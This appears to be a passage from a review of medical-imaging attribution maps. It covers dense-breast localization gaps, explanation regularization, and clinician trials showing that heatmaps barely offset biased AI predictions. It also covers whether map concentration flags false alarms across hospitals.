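The gap between attribution maps and experts' outlines seems well established, but its cause isn't. A map can score low because it faithfully shows that the network uses something outside the outline, because it misrepresents a sound network, or because both the map and the network are flawed. Saporta and colleagues worry most about the second case, where a hospital might reject a sound network because of its map.

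### Are maps worse in dense breasts?

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tried to separate these causes. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so Jaheen asked whether attribution maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The data were 1,345 views of breasts with cancer from a public collection of digitised films. Jaheen trained three convolutional networks to tell malignant from benign lesions and applied Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion to each.

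The peak of the Grad-CAM map was within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of the dense breasts and 58% of the others. Chance can't explain the difference, because a randomly placed peak would have been that close slightly more often in dense breasts.

Jaheen's other measure, the energy lift, compares the average score inside the lesion with the average score in the rest of the breast:

lift = log₂ [ (E / π) / ((1 − E) / (1 − π)) ]

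Here E is the lesion's share of the map's positive scores and π is its share of the breast's area. (The published formula also mixes in 1% of a uniform map to keep the result finite.) If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the positive scores, the lift is about 2.4 bits. A uniform map gets 0 whatever the lesion's size, and each extra bit doubles the ratio.

| Method | Gap in lift, dense minus other breasts | Gap after adjusting for case mix |
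|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 |

The adjustment compares similar cases, mainly by accounting for lesion type. Calcifications (clusters of calcium specks) made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in other breasts, and their maps scored 1.81 bits lower than maps of solid masses. Case mix explained about half or more of every gap in lift and roughly half of the gaps in hit rate.

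Only occlusion kept a significant gap in lift, and I would not give it much weight. The gap came mostly from one of the three networks, an EfficientNet. When Jaheen let case mix affect each method differently, all three gaps shrank to about −0.2 bits and none was significant.

Whether to adjust for lesion type is also debatable. Dense tissue may hide masses while leaving calcifications visible, in which case density causes the high share of calcifications. Adjusting only for factors that density can't influence left Grad-CAM with a gap of −0.51 bits. Patients with dense breasts get worse maps whether or not adjusting for lesion type is right.

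Several controls then look for the source of the unadjusted gaps.

| Possible source | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Score a map of local contrast that uses no network | 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts |
| The method, whatever the network has learned | Replace the learned weights with random ones | No gap between dense and other breasts |
| The classifier | Fill in the lesion, then compare the fall in the score with the fall after filling same-shaped areas elsewhere | Networks relied less on lesions in dense breasts |
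| The map's faithfulness | Remove the most and the least relevant pixels with ROAD and compute the SRG | No reliable gap after adjustment |

The contrast map showed a smaller gap than every attribution method, which suggests that the image was not the only cause, although after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only for occlusion. If the methods favoured fatty breasts regardless of training, the random networks should have shown a gap too. The third control is the most informative because it measures the network without using a map. It suggests that some maps missed the cancer because the classifier relied on it less.

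That control has a weakness in dense breasts, though. The software fills the hole with the white of the surrounding tissue, which the network may still score as a mass. The score would then fall less than in a fatty breast, even if the network used both lesions equally. The study also can't cover cancers that dense tissue hid completely, because radiologists had found every lesion in the collection.

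### Better-placed maps that are no more faithful

One response to poor localization is to train the network to produce better maps. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* tests this on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without an extra term in the training error. The term is smaller when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice matches the flipped or cropped map of the original. It doesn't use the tumour outlines.

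| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total score inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Iterative removal of regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization measures improved, but the removal tests gave mixed results. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and iterative removal, which divides the slice into 70 regions and deletes them in order of their average score, stayed the same. For meningiomas, however, deletion improved and insertion got worse.

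The differences in insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the variation between the study's five patient splits, so they may be noise. Removal scores are also hard to compare between two models, as with the lung CT networks. The study therefore shows that the gain in localization gave no reason to expect a gain in faithfulness, but not that faithfulness stayed the same.

The networks recognised more than 94% of pituitary tumours, but the map's peak fell on the tumour only 7% of the time with ordinary training and 13% with the extra term. The reason may be that the networks use the surrounding anatomy. Earlier work on this collection had shown that the type of tumour can be predicted from that anatomy and the choice of slice, without the tumour itself. If the networks do use the anatomy, a faithful map should highlight areas outside the tumour's outline. Moving the map onto the tumour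 would then make it less faithful, unless training also changed what the networks use.

A map can also locate disease without describing the classifier. Qiu made one by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays, using a pretrained network that had not been trained on diagnoses. The map marks whatever is unusual, which in a sick patient is often the disease. Averaged over eight findings, 50% of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.1, compared with 48% for CAM and 53% for Grad-CAM.

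Qiu then multiplied this map by the classifier's CAM map. The combined map had the best overlap at this threshold, at 60%, but it was the least faithful of the three when Qiu covered patches and measured the classifier's response. A company that chose its heatmaps by localization alone would therefore pick the least faithful one.

### What heatmaps did to clinicians' decisions

A faithful map might still not help its reader. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions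 they saw came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

Without any AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

| Predictions shown | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions caused harm, and the heatmaps reduced it by only 2.3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is possible, but even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left some of the harm.

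According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The experiment was therefore a favourable case for heatmaps, because the evidence of bias was on the screen, yet the participants' accuracy still fell by about nine points. The participants judged written cases rather than patients on a ward, and radiologists might have noticed more than these hospital generalists did.

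Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. Of the studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported better understanding, 24 of 33 reported more trust and 23 of 34 reported better decisions.

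The last figure probably overstates what explanations do. One of the positive examples is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added. Most of the gain came from the predictions, and the further gain from the maps was not significant. A study that only compares AI plus a heatmap with no AI can't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the predictions. The test of prototypes for harmful EEG patterns had the same problem.

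Other studies in the review are less encouraging:

- In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients. They did not change their diagnoses.
- Among 28 clinicians who assessed breast cancer cases, more detailed explanations were harder to understand, didn't affect trust and made diagnoses less accurate.
- Among 27 ophthalmologists, what participants thought they understood often differed from what they did understand.

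Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one study that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. Both positive studies used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think, for example by presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses, whereas an ordinary heatmap supports only the network's answer.

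More trust is therefore not a benefit in itself. A map that makes clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions will raise survey trust scores, but it will also lead clinicians to accept more of the model's errors.

### Should a patient's map reassure anyone?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations produced after the fact can't provide assurance about an individual patient. A map marks a location but doesn't show which feature the network detected there, so a radiologist who sees a bright patch over a pneumonia has to guess why the area is highlighted, and will naturally assume the reason is a good one.

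Chapagai and colleagues put a version of this claim to a test. They took two networks trained at one American hospital and ran them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly its map was concentrated on the chest. They then asked how well this separated correct reports from false alarms, using an AUC on which 0.5 is guessing. For comparison, they used the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the decision threshold. These are the results for the convolutional network:

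| Hospital | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map on the chest | The network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was only a modest guide to which predictions were wrong, but the maps were useless for this at two of the three hospitals. Adding them to a confidence-based warning system calibrated at the training hospital never helped noticeably, and in Hanoi it made the system worse. Among predictions of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often at the training hospital but less often in Hanoi.

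This makes sense for a network that averages its feature maps before a single final layer, because its logit is a sum of local scores. A confident false alarm therefore needs high local scores somewhere on the map, and these usually lie in the chest, as they do for a correct report.

The measure is crude. A map that highlights the wrong lung counts as fully plausible, though a radiologist would notice the error. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test radiologists, so their result is stronger evidence against a simple automatic check than against a careful human one. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is better evidence on human readers, and it supports the same conclusion.

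*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives one of the main defenses of heatmaps, which is that most networks in hospitals are black boxes and maps are needed to audit them. This is a good argument for using maps in audits, but it doesn't extend to a clinician with one patient and one map, who can't test the network as an auditor can. An auditor can look at hundreds of maps, suspect that the network relies on side markers or chest tubes, and edit the images to check.

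A bare "Malignant, confidence: 94%" gives a doctor too little to work with, but a heatmap helps only if it adds information about whether the 94% is right, and so far there is little evidence that it does. Durak and colleagues advise radiologists to confirm a finding independently even when the heatmap highlights the right place, and warn against comparing several maps and choosing the one that fits one's own impression.

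Durak and colleagues point out that the right to an explanation of an individual decision in the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to medical devices. That right is therefore not a legal reason to use heatmaps.

A hospital may prevent more errors by checking the decision thresholds on its own patients. At Stanford, the convolutional network still generally ranked X-rays with fluid in the lungs above those without it (AUC 0.83). But with the threshold from its training hospital, it reported the finding in less than 1% of the patients who had it. The patients it missed would have had no heatmap of a positive finding to inspect.
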